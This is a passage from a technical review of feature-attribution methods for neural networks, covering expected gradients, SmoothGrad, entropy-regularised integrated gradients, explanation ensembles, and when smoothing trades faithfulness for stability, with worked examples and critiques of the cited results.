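| Average of the two | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The baselines have outputs of 0 and 2, so the mean output is 1 and the averaged scores correctly sum to 0.5. But x₁ gets a score of 0, even though raising it by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.1. Its value is above one baseline and below the other by the same amount, so its scores against the two baselines cancel.

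An attribution of 0 for x₁ is correct if we want to know why the output is above average. If x₁ is a loan applicant's income and the applicant earns an average amount, income can't explain why their rating is better than average. But the 0 would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the model uses income at all.

For any model that adds up a separate function fᵢ of each feature, expected gradients gives feature i the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(x′ᵢ)]. The score is zero when the feature contributes as much at this input as it does on average over the baselines.

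Erion and colleagues list sensitivity among the properties of expected gradients, meaning that a feature the model ignores scores 0. Averaging preserves this property. Sarpong and Commey use "sensitivity" for the converse, that a feature which changes the prediction must get a nonzero score. The example violates the converse because x₁ changes the prediction by 0.5 with every baseline, but the changes go in opposite directions and its scores average to 0.

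An auditor can detect the cancellation by checking the separate attributions before averaging them. In the example, the scores for x₁ have a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 0.5. Explaining many inputs also helps, because x₁ has a nonzero score wherever its value differs from the average. Erion and colleagues rank features across a whole dataset by their mean absolute score, which stops positive and negative scores for different inputs from cancelling.

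Averaging over a narrower set of baselines addresses a more specific question, such as why this applicant's rating differs from those of approved applicants. Some subjects have a natural comparison. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on integrated gradients, cites work in particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros.

### Noisy baselines and noisy inputs

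With enough draws, expected gradients gives an exact breakdown of f(x) − E[f(x′)] for the original model f, while SmoothGrad converges to the gradient of a surrogate, the smoothed model. But a breakdown of this difference doesn't give the slope at x. For the model x₁ + x₂ at (0.5, 1), SmoothGrad gives the scores (1, 1), which show that the model uses both features equally.

The two methods look most alike when the baselines are noisy copies of the input itself. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes Gaussian noise around x as a common choice of baselines. Writing x′ = x + ε turns expected gradients into

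E[−εᵢ × ∂f(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ]

Sturmfels and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which flips the sign of every score. They compare this formula with a version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input x + ε. Expected gradients multiplies by the noise alone and takes gradients all along the path, while SmoothGrad takes them only at the noisy input.

Because the multiplier is different, every feature's expected score is 0 in a linear model, where the gradient is constant and the noise averages to 0. For 3a − b, SmoothGrad gives (3, −1), but Gaussian baselines give (0, 0) in expectation at every noise level. By completeness, the expected scores sum to f(x) − f_σ(x), which is only the change in output caused by smoothing. If the model has second derivatives, then by Stein's lemma each expected score is −σ²/2 times a weighted average of the second derivative in that feature,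 so the method measures curvature instead of slope. If the model is nearly linear around x, a picture made from a finite number of draws will show mostly sampling error.

Sturmfels and colleagues keep the noisy baselines within the valid pixel range, which makes the noise lopsided for very dark and very bright pixels. In a linear model, those pixels can keep a nonzero score only because of this limit on the range.

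They also suggest that SmoothGrad pictures look smooth because independent noise breaks up the correlation between neighbouring pixels. That can't be the whole explanation, since SmoothGrad also smooths the gradient of a single ReLU unit, which has only one input.

*FRInGe* says that expected gradients improves stability in practice. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but that is different from stability under small changes in the input. At a fixed α, the gradients are evaluated at the points αx + (1 − α)x′. When α is near 0, these points are widely spread, so jumps in the gradient average out. As α approaches 1, the points converge on x and averaging has less effect.

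### Comparing the baselines

Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of whether an attribution finds the features that matter most. It beat integrated gradients, which uses a single baseline, on 17 of them, but mostly by small margins, such as 3.73 to 3.67 on a measure where raw gradients scored 0.10. They calculated a p-value of 0.00007 as if the 18 results were independent, but the results come from the same data, so it overstates the evidence.

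Sturmfels and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 photographs and measured the fall in the network's output. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline has an advantage when it and the test represent missing information in the same way. They reached no conclusion about which baseline is best.

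They also trained a network on handwritten digits after changing the brightness of each image's top left corner to indicate the digit. The network relied heavily on the corner, and expected gradients highlighted it. The corner was black for the digit 0, so integrated gradients with a black baseline would have given it no attribution in those images.

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This could happen because the training images used as baselines differ from the input in their backgrounds as well as in their objects, so background pixels receive some of the attribution. But background that looks irrelevant to a person may matter to the network, as the corner did in the digit experiment.

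### Paths through inputs the model never saw

Even when baselines are drawn from the data, the path from baseline to input can still leave the data. The midpoint between two photographs is a blend of both, and the network may never have seen anything like it. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that removal tests face the same objection.

Completeness holds however strangely the model behaves on the blends, because the sum depends only on the two endpoints. The division among features can change a great deal. Suppose two features are always 0 or 1 in real data, such as answers to yes-or-no questions, and compare these models:

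f = x₁ + x₂

g = x₁ + x₂ + 6(x₁ − x₂)x₁(1 − x₁)

The extra term in g is 0 at all four possible inputs, so f and g always make the same predictions. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (1, 1) for f and (2, 0) for g. These attributions differ only because of how the models behave at fractional values, which no real input can have. Averaging over all four possible baselines reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, giving (0.5, 0.5) for f and (0.75, 0.25) for g.

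Each attribution is exact for its own function, but the difference between the attributions is meaningless to someone who cares only about predictions on real inputs.

Methods based on Shapley values can avoid the fractional values by switching each feature directly from its baseline value to its actual one. Sarpong and Commey describe two ways of handling the features that haven't been switched. The first draws their values from the reference data regardless of the other features, which can produce combinations that never occur. The second conditions on the features already switched, which stays within the data but requires estimating many conditional averages. The two methods agree in general only when the features are independent.

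### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, try to stabilise integrated gradients without averaging over baselines. Their method, ERIG, uses one baseline, normally black, and follows the usual straight path. At each step it takes the change in the model's output and divides it among the features with the weights

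wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is feature i's gradient at that point and τ is the temperature. ERIG adds up each feature's shares along the path. Since the weights sum to 1 at every step, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). As τ grows, the shares become more equal, and in the limit all N features get the same score, (f(x) − f(x′))/N.

The formula doesn't contain xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel can get credit with a black baseline. But a feature can also get credit for a change it didn't contribute to. For x₁ + x₂ at (0, 1) with baseline (0, 0), only x₂ changes, but both gradients are 1, so ERIG gives each feature 0.5. Even a feature the model ignores gets some credit. For a model of two features a and b that outputs 3a, ERIG with a temperature of 3 attributes about 5% of the change to b.

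**The stability theorem** assumes that the model's slope never exceeds L and that its gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. If P is the length of the path, a small shift of length δ in the input changes the attribution by at most

(L + MP/2)δ + (L²MP/2τ)δ

plus terms of order δ². The first part bounds the effect of changes in the output steps, and the second bounds the effect of changes in the weights. Raising τ shrinks only the second part. The guarantee is therefore strongest when every feature gets the same score, which makes the attribution useless for comparing features. L and M are generally impossible to compute for deep networks, so Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 by experiment.

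ReLU networks violate the second assumption because their gradients jump. Myana and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to the smoothed model f_σ, which they can bring as close to f as they like by shrinking σ. But their bound on M for f_σ grows in proportion to 1/σ, so the guarantee becomes worthless as f_σ approaches f.

The measurements cover six image classifiers. To test stability, Myana and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs and randomly perturbed each one 50 times, changing each pixel value by up to 0.1. The table gives their results for ResNet-101. IDGI is an earlier method that divides the change in output at each step among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. Relative instability is the proportional change in the attribution divided by the proportional change in the input. The insertion test adds pixels in order of their scores, and the deletion test removes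 them in that order.

| Method | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Relative instability (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.14 | 102 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 19 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| ERIG | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

ERIG's max-sensitivity is about 8,000 times lower than integrated gradients', but its relative instability is only 28 times lower. Max-sensitivity depends on the size of the scores, so a method that spreads a fixed total thinly over many pixels has an advantage. If the output rises by 10 between the baseline and an image with 150,528 entries, equal scores for each entry would form a vector of length 0.026. If a shift in the input changed the rise by 1%, that vector would change by 0.00026, which is within the range of ERIG's max-sensitivity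 on the six networks. The relative measure is better evidence that ERIG is more stable, though equal scores could do well on it too.

On faithfulness, ERIG was about level with the best of the other methods, leading by 0.44% on average across the six networks. The tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so they can't show whether the sizes of the scores are meaningful. At any single step, ERIG and IDGI rank features identically, since both give more weight to larger squared gradients. A large τ makes the scores nearly equal but hardly changes their order.

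Myana and colleagues also tried restoring the sign of each gradient, so that shares with opposite signs cancel along the path. On ResNet-101, this improved the overlap with the labelled object from 0.16 to 0.25, but worsened the insertion score from 0.49 to 0.31 and the deletion score from 0.33 to 0.70. As with opposing baselines, cancellation removed credit from pixels that affected the output.

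ERIG became less stable on four of the six networks when combined with SmoothGrad, as measured by both max-sensitivity and relative instability. On ResNet-101, max-sensitivity rose from 0.00009 to 0.0003. Myana and colleagues call the methods complementary because the combination was far more stable on average than SmoothGrad combined with other path methods, but that comparison doesn't show that adding SmoothGrad improves ERIG. To keep the total at 200 gradients, they used 10 noisy copies with 20 path steps each, whereas ERIG alone used 200 steps. The loss of stability could come from the shorter paths, the small number of copies or the noise itself. The estimated pixel-to-pixel noise within each attribution fell on all six networks, including the four where the attributions became less stable.

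## Combining different attribution methods

An explanation ensemble averages the scores that different methods give for the same prediction, whereas SmoothGrad and expected gradients each average the results of a single method. The methods in an ensemble may describe different functions, which makes it harder to say what their average describes.

### The mean, and the mean divided by disagreement

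Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, proposed two simple ensembles. Write φʲ for the attribution from method j and J for the number of methods. The first ensemble is the plain mean:

φ_mean = (1/J) Σⱼ φʲ

The second divides each feature's mean score by the disagreement about that feature:

φ_var,ᵢ = φ_mean,ᵢ / (sᵢ + c)

Here sᵢ is the standard deviation of the J scores for feature i, and the constant c prevents division by numbers near zero. Suppose two methods both give one pixel a score of 0.5, but one method gives a second pixel 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Both pixels have a mean of 0.5, but with c = 0.1 the first pixel's combined score is 5 and the second's is 1.

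In their experiments, Rieger and Hansen set c to ten times the average standard deviation, so a pixel with average disagreement scores only 9% lower than it would with no disagreement. This probably explains why the two ensembles performed almost identically.

Their main test removed segments of ImageNet photographs in order of importance and measured how quickly the output fell. On ResNet101, the plain mean scored 81.1, compared with 77.8 for the best single method. On ResNet50, the plain mean tied with guided backpropagation, a variant of the raw gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Dividing by disagreement never added more than 0.5 to the plain mean's score on any of the five networks. On two sets of small, simple images, the ensembles were about level with the best single method.

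The theoretical case for averaging depends on each prediction having a true attribution. If it does, the mean's squared distance from the true attribution is no greater than the average squared distance of the attributions being averaged. But methods that measure different things may not share a true attribution.

### What normalisation discards

Raw gradients are in units of output per unit of a feature, while integrated gradients are in units of output. Without rescaling, the method with the largest values would dominate the mean.

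*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) takes the absolute value of every score and divides by the largest, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1. For the model 3a − b at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (3, −1), which adds up to the change in output, 2. After normalisation the scores are (1, 0.33). The minus sign is gone, so b appears to have raised the output when it lowered it. The scores also no longer satisfy completeness, because they add up to 1.33 instead of 2.

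When the scores lose their sign and none is negative, the attribution also predicts the same direction of change whichever part of a photograph we blur. No weighted combination of such attributions can distinguish patches that support the predicted class from patches that count against it.

Other ensembles keep the signs of the scores. *MESD* (2026), which compares explanations across social groups, divides each attribution by the sum of its absolute scores. This turns (3, −1) into (0.75, −0.25) and changes the total from 2 to 0.5.

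However, signed scores can cancel when averaged, as they did with opposing baselines. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) raises this objection to the plain mean. Its ensemble penalises features when the methods disagree on their sign, but still treats them as somewhat relevant.

### Fitting the weights to a quality measure

Decker and colleagues avoid the need for a true attribution by choosing weights that minimise a measurable error. Their method works for any quality measure of the form

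Q(φ) = E‖Aφ − t‖²

Here A is a random query that extracts one or more numbers from the attribution φ, and t is the target those numbers should match. For infidelity, A is a shift in the input, so Aφ is the predicted change in output and t is the actual change. Average sensitivity measures the average change in the attribution over random neighbours, whereas max-sensitivity measures the largest. For average sensitivity, A leaves the attribution unchanged, and t is the attribution at the neighbour.

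The ensemble is φ_w = Σⱼ wⱼφʲ, with weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1. On any query, its error is the weighted average of its members' errors, so the expected squared error is

Q(φ_w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼMᵢⱼ

Each Mᵢⱼ is the average product of the errors of methods i and j. When i = j, it is the method's average squared error. When i and j differ, it shows whether the two methods tend to make the same mistakes. Minimising this expression under the constraints on the weights is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

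Suppose two methods have squared errors of 1 and 2, and their mistakes are unrelated, so M₁₂ = 0. The best weights are ⅔ and ⅓, and the ensemble's error is 0.67, lower than either method's. The worse method still helps because its mistakes partly offset the other's. If M₁₂ were 1 or more, the better method would get all the weight.

Decker and colleagues fit new weights for every prediction. They offer three versions, which minimise infidelity, average sensitivity or the sum of both.

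The stability version keeps the weights fixed when comparing an input with its neighbours. Explaining a neighbour separately would involve fitting new weights for it, which could change the attribution further, but the fitting objective doesn't account for this.

### The theorem

Decker and colleagues prove that the ensemble's error equals the weighted mean of its members' errors minus a diversity term:

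Q(φ_w) = Σⱼ wⱼQ(φʲ) − E[Σⱼ wⱼ‖A(φʲ − φ_w)‖²]

To see why, take a query that extracts one number. Write pⱼ for method j's answer and p for the ensemble's, which is the weighted mean of the pⱼ. Splitting pⱼ − t into (pⱼ − p) + (p − t) and squaring gives

Σⱼ wⱼ(pⱼ − t)² = Σⱼ wⱼ(pⱼ − p)² + (p − t)²

The cross term vanishes because the weighted deviations from a weighted mean sum to zero. Rearranging gives the result for one query, and averaging over queries gives the theorem.

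For example, suppose two methods give the attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the target is (1, 0), and A leaves the attribution unchanged. The squared errors are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. The equal-weight ensemble is (0.5, 0.5). Each member's squared distance from it is 0.5, so the diversity term is 0.5 and the ensemble's error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is lower than the members' average error but higher than the first method's error.

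If the target were (0.5, 0.5), each member would have an error of 0.5 and the ensemble would have none. The diversity term is 0.5 in both cases, because it depends only on how far apart the members are. When members disagree, the ensemble's error is therefore always lower than their average error, but not necessarily lower than the best member's.

For average sensitivity, each method's target is its own attribution at the neighbouring input. The same algebra works if we replace the attributions with their changes between the two inputs. The diversity term then measures how differently the attributions change. Averaging two methods doesn't make them more stable if their attributions change in the same way, even if their scores are very different.

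Fitting the weights gives a stronger guarantee than the theorem does. On the queries used for fitting, the ensemble is never worse than its best member, because the program can give all the weight to one method. Performance on new queries is less certain.

Decker and colleagues bound how much worse the fitted weights can do than the best possible weights, and their bound shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of queries used for fitting. With seven methods, 50 queries and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 3.9 times the largest squared error that any of the methods makes on any query. The actual shortfall can't exceed that largest error, so the bound is uninformative until m passes about 770, and evidence that 50 queries are enough has to come from experiments.

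### The ImageNet experiments

Decker and colleagues explained the predictions of each of several networks on 500 ImageNet photographs. They fitted the weights on 50 random queries per photograph and tested them on 200 new queries. They measured infidelity by blurring a random fifth of the image and sensitivity by changing each pixel by up to 0.1.

The table shows results for ResNet18. Its two columns come from separate experiments with different sets of seven methods, so the two numbers in a row belong to different ensembles. The infidelity set included three methods from the Grad-CAM family, which score regions of an image using the network's later layers, and the sensitivity set included guided backpropagation.

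| Attribution on ResNet18 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2.916 | 0.779 |
| Guided backpropagation | not in this set | 0.483 |
| Plain mean | 2.928 | 0.529 |
| Mean divided by disagreement | 2.945 | 0.518 |
| Weights fitted to infidelity | 2.595 | 0.471 |
| Weights fitted to sensitivity | 2.956 | 0.410 |
| Weights fitted to both | 2.729 | 0.427 |

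The seven methods in the infidelity column average 3.194. The plain mean has lower infidelity than that, as the theorem requires, but slightly higher infidelity than SmoothGrad alone. On each of the five networks in the infidelity experiment, at least one single method had lower infidelity than the plain mean.

On new queries, weights fitted to infidelity gave 7% to 13% lower infidelity than the best single method, depending on the network. Weights fitted to sensitivity gave 15% to 32% lower average sensitivity than the most stable single method. The weights fitted to infidelity also did best when the test replaced pixels with zeros or the mean colour, although the fitting had used blurring.

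An attribution can have lower infidelity than others and still predict changes in the output poorly. On ResNet18, the best ensemble's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. The correlation for the best single method was 0.46.

Decker and colleagues also combined six versions of LIME, which differed in how they divided the image and how strongly they favoured sparse explanations. Sparse versions got more weight when the object was small than when it filled most of the picture. Users can therefore fit weights instead of guessing some settings.

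On ResNet18, fitting to infidelity took about 0.75 seconds per photograph. Fitting to sensitivity took about 7.5 seconds because it has to rerun all seven methods for every neighbour.

### Improvement on one measure only

Stability-fitted weights had an infidelity of 2.956 on ResNet18, 14% higher than that of the faithfulness-fitted weights and slightly higher than the plain mean's. The other two convolutional networks showed the same pattern. On the two transformers, stability-fitted weights had lower infidelity than the plain mean. Fitting to stability therefore clearly raised infidelity relative to what other weights could have achieved, but not relative to the plain mean.

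A guarantee for infidelity doesn't apply to other measures of faithfulness either. When Decker and colleagues removed the top 10% of pixels in a test on ResNet18, the score for the correct class fell by 2.66 with the faithfulness-fitted ensemble, 3.09 with guided backpropagation alone and 3.36 with the stability-fitted ensemble. A larger fall indicates a more faithful attribution, so the stability-fitted ensemble did better on this test than the faithfulness-fitted one.

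*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity and two removal-based measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This can happen even with a linear model. For 3a + 2b at (1, 1), if each shift sets one randomly chosen feature to zero, the scores (2.4, 2.5) have an infidelity of about 0.3 and the scores (10, 0) have 26.5. But the second attribution does better on the removal test, because it ranks a highest, and removing a lowers the output by 3. The first ranks b highest, and removing b lowers the output by 2.

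Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring faithfulness doesn't determine such choices, and that they have to be made according to the intended use. For example, a lender telling an applicant which factors mattered most needs the factors ranked correctly, while someone predicting the effect of changing a factor needs attributions of the right size.

**No weighting removes an error that all the methods share.** Suppose the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and two methods give (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4). Equal weights correct the first two scores, but the third stays at 0.4, although the model ignores that feature. Since the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the ensemble's score for a feature lies between the methods' lowest and highest scores for it. Decker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a diverse set of methods.

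### Do stability-fitted weights favour guided backpropagation?

Guided backpropagation had the lowest average sensitivity of any single method on three of the four networks where Decker and colleagues tested it. Its pictures are also known to change little when random numbers replace the network's weights. An optimiser that maximises only stability could therefore favour a method that depends too little on the model. If the set included a constant attribution, the optimiser would give that attribution all the weight.

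*Provably Better Explanations* plots only the weights fitted to both measures together, so it doesn't show directly which methods get the most weight when the weights are fitted to stability alone. The plotted weights vary widely between photographs, and for many methods they cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

One test on ResNet18 added methods to the stability-fitted ensemble one at a time. With DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those at a baseline, and VarGrad, the ensemble had an average sensitivity of 0.52. Adding guided backpropagation lowered it to 0.43, and adding four more methods lowered it only to 0.41. This is indirect evidence that the ensemble relied heavily on guided backpropagation, but the test used only one order, so it doesn't show how much another method would have helped if added third.

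Fitted weights can also improve stability without guided backpropagation. Decker and colleagues left it out for one network, MLP-Mixer, and fitting still lowered average sensitivity to 0.473, compared with 0.554 for the best single method. Guided backpropagation also can't explain the infidelity of 2.956 on ResNet18, because it wasn't in the set of methods combined for that result.

### Agreement as evidence

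The average of several methods' scores doesn't show whether the methods agree. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same mean as 0.9 and 0.1, but the methods support each other only in the first case. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that agreement between methods that aren't prone to the same errors is a reason to trust an explanation. Each additional method that agrees makes it less likely that the result comes from a peculiarity of one method.

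They add that all methods may agree and still be wrong. They therefore first require each method to give consistent explanations in relevantly similar cases, though they don't consider this sufficient. The requirement helps exclude erratic methods, but a method whose explanations don't depend on the model can still meet it.

The argument needs methods whose errors are independent, but many attribution methods share components. Sarpong and Commey list several exact relationships between methods. For instance, in a ReLU network without bias terms, one common form of layer-wise relevance propagation equals the raw gradient multiplied by the input, so agreement between them confirms only that the software works. Similarly, agreement between SmoothGrad and C-LIME follows from the theorem that they have the same expected output.

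*EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain recordings, measures agreement by the average rank correlation between all pairs of methods and treats a high value as strong evidence of robustness. But three variants of one gradient method could produce a high value while providing almost no independent evidence.

Comparing methods can also show which parts of an explanation to trust. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model. Their lists of the ten most important features overlapped by 80%, but their orderings agreed no more than chance could explain. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the scores would have placed that feature somewhere in between and hidden the disagreement. *Accurate Ensembles* therefore argues that combining the sets of features is more defensible than averaging the scores.

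Disagreement between attribution methods can also reveal tampering. Rieger and Hansen altered photographs so that each photograph's attribution resembled that of another image. Alterations designed for guided backpropagation worked much less well on layer-wise relevance propagation, so a user comparing the two would have had a warning.

The plain mean of three methods was also harder to manipulate than single methods when attacked directly. The attack raised the attribution's correlation with the attacker's target by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. However, the mean showed no sign that it had been manipulated.

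### Methods that answer different questions

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of that disagreement needn't be error. Take

f = x₁x₂ + 0.8x₃

at (1, 1, 1), with baseline (0, 0, 0). One method sets each feature to zero in turn and records the fall in output. Integrated gradients divides the total change among the features.

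| Attribution at (1, 1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when the feature is removed | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Average of the two | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The first method measures the effect of removing each feature and ranks x₃ last. The second measures each feature's share of the output and ranks x₃ first. Both are exactly right about what they measure. Removing x₁ eliminates the whole product x₁x₂, so the output falls by 1, but the second method divides the credit for that product between x₁ and x₂. The average of the two scores for x₁ is neither the effect of removing it nor its share of the output.

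Averaging SmoothGrad at two noise levels with fixed weights gives the gradient of the same weighted average of the two smoothed models. But an ensemble generally isn't the exact attribution of any obvious surrogate model if it mixes gradients with methods that divide the output among features, takes absolute values or refits its weights for each image. Fitting the weights to minimize infidelity at least gives the ensemble a definite purpose, which is to predict how the output responds to the chosen input shifts.

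Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a set of perturbations and a definition of an absent feature, and that it otherwise reflects those choices. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their assumptions and measuring each one's sampling error. A study should report that the methods substantively disagree only if all of these match. Without that check, an analyst might mistake the two exact answers in the table for errors and average them.

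The principle goes too far in one respect. For the additive model x₁ + x₂ + 0.8x₃, both methods in the table give (1, 1, 0.8). They disagree about f because f multiplies two features. Whether these two methods disagree therefore depends on the model, and their disagreement about f shows an interaction that is hidden when they are averaged.

*GRANITE* (2026) uses this. It traces disagreement between methods to how they treat interactions and correlated features, and divides the inputs into regions where these matter least. For example, if x₂ is always 0 or 1, f equals 0.8x₃ when x₂ = 0 and x₁ + 0.8x₃ when x₂ = 1. Within each region, the two methods agree on the scores for x₁ and x₃, and those scores still describe the original model.

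## When smoothing costs faithfulness and when it does not

Whether smoothing makes an attribution more or less faithful depends largely on which input changes the measure of faithfulness uses. An attribution may predict a model's response to large changes well and its response to tiny changes badly, so two proofs that seem to conflict can both be right. Yeh and colleagues (2019) proved that smoothing can make an attribution both more stable and more faithful. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more stable.

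### Why averaging makes attributions more stable

We can smooth any attribution φ by averaging it over the inputs z around x, using a kernel k(x, z) as the weights:

φ_k(x) = ∫ φ(z) k(x, z) dz

Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed attribution at x is no greater than the average max-sensitivity of the original attribution at the neighbours:

SENS_MAX(φ_k, f, x, r) ≤ ∫ SENS_MAX(φ, f, z, r) k(x, z) dz

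When x moves by a small amount, every neighbour in the average moves with it. The change in the average attribution is therefore the average of the changes in the neighbours' attributions, and its length can't exceed the average length of those changes. The proof works for kernels that depend only on the difference z − x, as a Gaussian does.

The bound can be very loose. In the striped function, the raw gradient's max-sensitivity at radius 0.2 is √2 if the input is within 0.2 of an edge, and 0 otherwise. About 57% of inputs are that close to an edge, so with a wide kernel the bound is 0.8. The smoothed gradient's true max-sensitivity is almost 0, because the raw gradient changes in opposite directions at neighboring edges and the changes cancel.

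Smoothing can also make an attribution less stable at a particular input. For a single ReLU unit at x = −σ, the raw gradient is 0 everywhere within σ/2 of that point, so its max-sensitivity at that radius is 0. The averaged gradient rises from 0.16 at x = −σ to 0.31 at x = −σ/2, so its max-sensitivity is 0.15. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares the smoothed attribution with the average over neighbours, some of which are near the kink.

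### When smoothing also lowers infidelity

If an attribution changes sharply between neighbouring inputs but the model's output doesn't, the attribution must be unfaithful somewhere nearby, at least for large shifts. Suppose the change in output that the attribution predicts for a given shift differs by 4 between two neighbouring inputs, while the actual change differs by at most 0.4. The prediction errors at the two inputs then differ by at least 3.6, so at least one of them must be 1.8 or more in size. Yeh and colleagues use this argument to derive a lower bound on the highest infidelity within a given radius.

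Those numbers come from the striped function at (20, 11.9), with a radius of 0.2 and shifts of 4. The bound is 1.8², or 3.24, and the raw gradient's actual infidelity is 4. With shifts of 0.05, the predictions differ by only 0.05 between the two stripes, so the bound gives no information. The raw gradient is exactly right there, though it is just as unstable.

Averaging can remove errors of this kind if the neighbours' attributions are wrong in different directions. The second theorem by Yeh and colleagues gives conditions under which it does. Write Δ(x) = f(x) − f(x − I) for the change in output caused by a shift I. The theorem compares four averages over the shifts, the first three of which are also averages over the neighbours z:

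- A is the squared error when a neighbour's attribution φ(z) predicts Δ(x), the change at x.
- B is the squared error when it predicts Δ(z), the change at its own input. This is the neighbours' average infidelity.
- D is the squared difference between Δ(z) and Δ(x).
- S is the infidelity of the smoothed attribution at x.

C₁ is the largest value of D/A at any input, and C₂ is the largest value of S/A. The theorem states that

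S ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × B

C₁ is small when the model's responses to a shift at x and at its neighbours differ little compared with the attributions' errors. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small when the neighbours' errors cancel. The theorem guarantees that smoothing brings infidelity below the neighbours' average when C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁.

The theorem's printed condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2 (about 0.71), is too loose. The bound is informative only when C₁ is below ¼, because its denominator is 0 at ¼ and negative above it, which would make the upper bound on a squared error negative.

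The proof discards the term D. Keeping it gives a better result, because the denominator becomes (1 − √C₁)², which is positive for any C₁ below 1. The guarantee is still weak when C₁ is large. At C₁ = 0.5, for example, smoothing is certain to help only if it removes more than 91% of the error.

Neither version of the theorem lets us predict from the model alone whether smoothing will help. Calculating C₂ requires S, the infidelity of the smoothed attribution, and once we have measured S, we can compare it directly with the original infidelity. The theorem is more useful for explaining why smoothing works when it does.

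The striped function meets both conditions when each shift lowers either a or b by 4. The output falls by 2 at every input, so D and C₁ are 0. With a wide kernel, half the neighbours have the gradient (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), and their errors of 2 and −2 cancel. C₂ and the infidelity of the smoothed attribution are therefore close to 0.

For max(a, b) at (20, 5), the same wide kernel includes many neighbours on the other side of the diagonal, where the model responds to b instead of a. A and D are both about 8, so C₁ is at least about 1 and even the improved theorem gives no guarantee. Smoothing raises infidelity here from 0 to about 4.

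A narrower kernel avoids that loss of faithfulness. With σ = 1, SmoothGrad still gives (1, 0) at (20, 5), so its infidelity stays at 0. At (10, 9.9), close to the diagonal, it gives about (0.53, 0.47) and lowers infidelity from the raw gradient's 7.6 to 3.8. The raw gradient does badly there because, as a is lowered by 4, the input soon enters the region where only b matters.

### What Yeh and colleagues measured

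In 2019, Yeh and colleagues ran experiments on 50 images each from MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures. They averaged attributions over 200 noisy copies, changing each pixel by up to 0.2. The infidelity values depend on the scale of each model's output and on the shifts, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Attribution | Max-sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
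|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raw gradient | 0.86, 0.23 | 4.12, 1.84 |
| MNIST, integrated gradients without the distance factor | 0.77, 0.22 | 2.75, 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |

Yeh and colleagues report that smoothing improved max-sensitivity and infidelity for every method on every dataset. Their results show this for MNIST, but on the other datasets some improvements were too small to appear at two decimal places. The rounded values stayed the same for the max-sensitivity of gradient times input on CIFAR-10 and the infidelity of guided backpropagation on ImageNet.

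Too much smoothing can reduce faithfulness. As the smoothing radius increased from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. The wide kernel on max(a, b) has the same effect because it averages over inputs where the model behaves differently.

They rescaled the attributions to minimise infidelity before measuring it, so smoothing must have improved the MNIST result by bringing the scores into better proportion to one another, not only by shrinking overly large gradients. But the shifts used for the MNIST gradients replaced the whole digit with a noisy black image, a much larger change than the noise used for smoothing. The results therefore show that smoothing helped predict the effect of removing a digit, but not how it affected predictions for slight changes.

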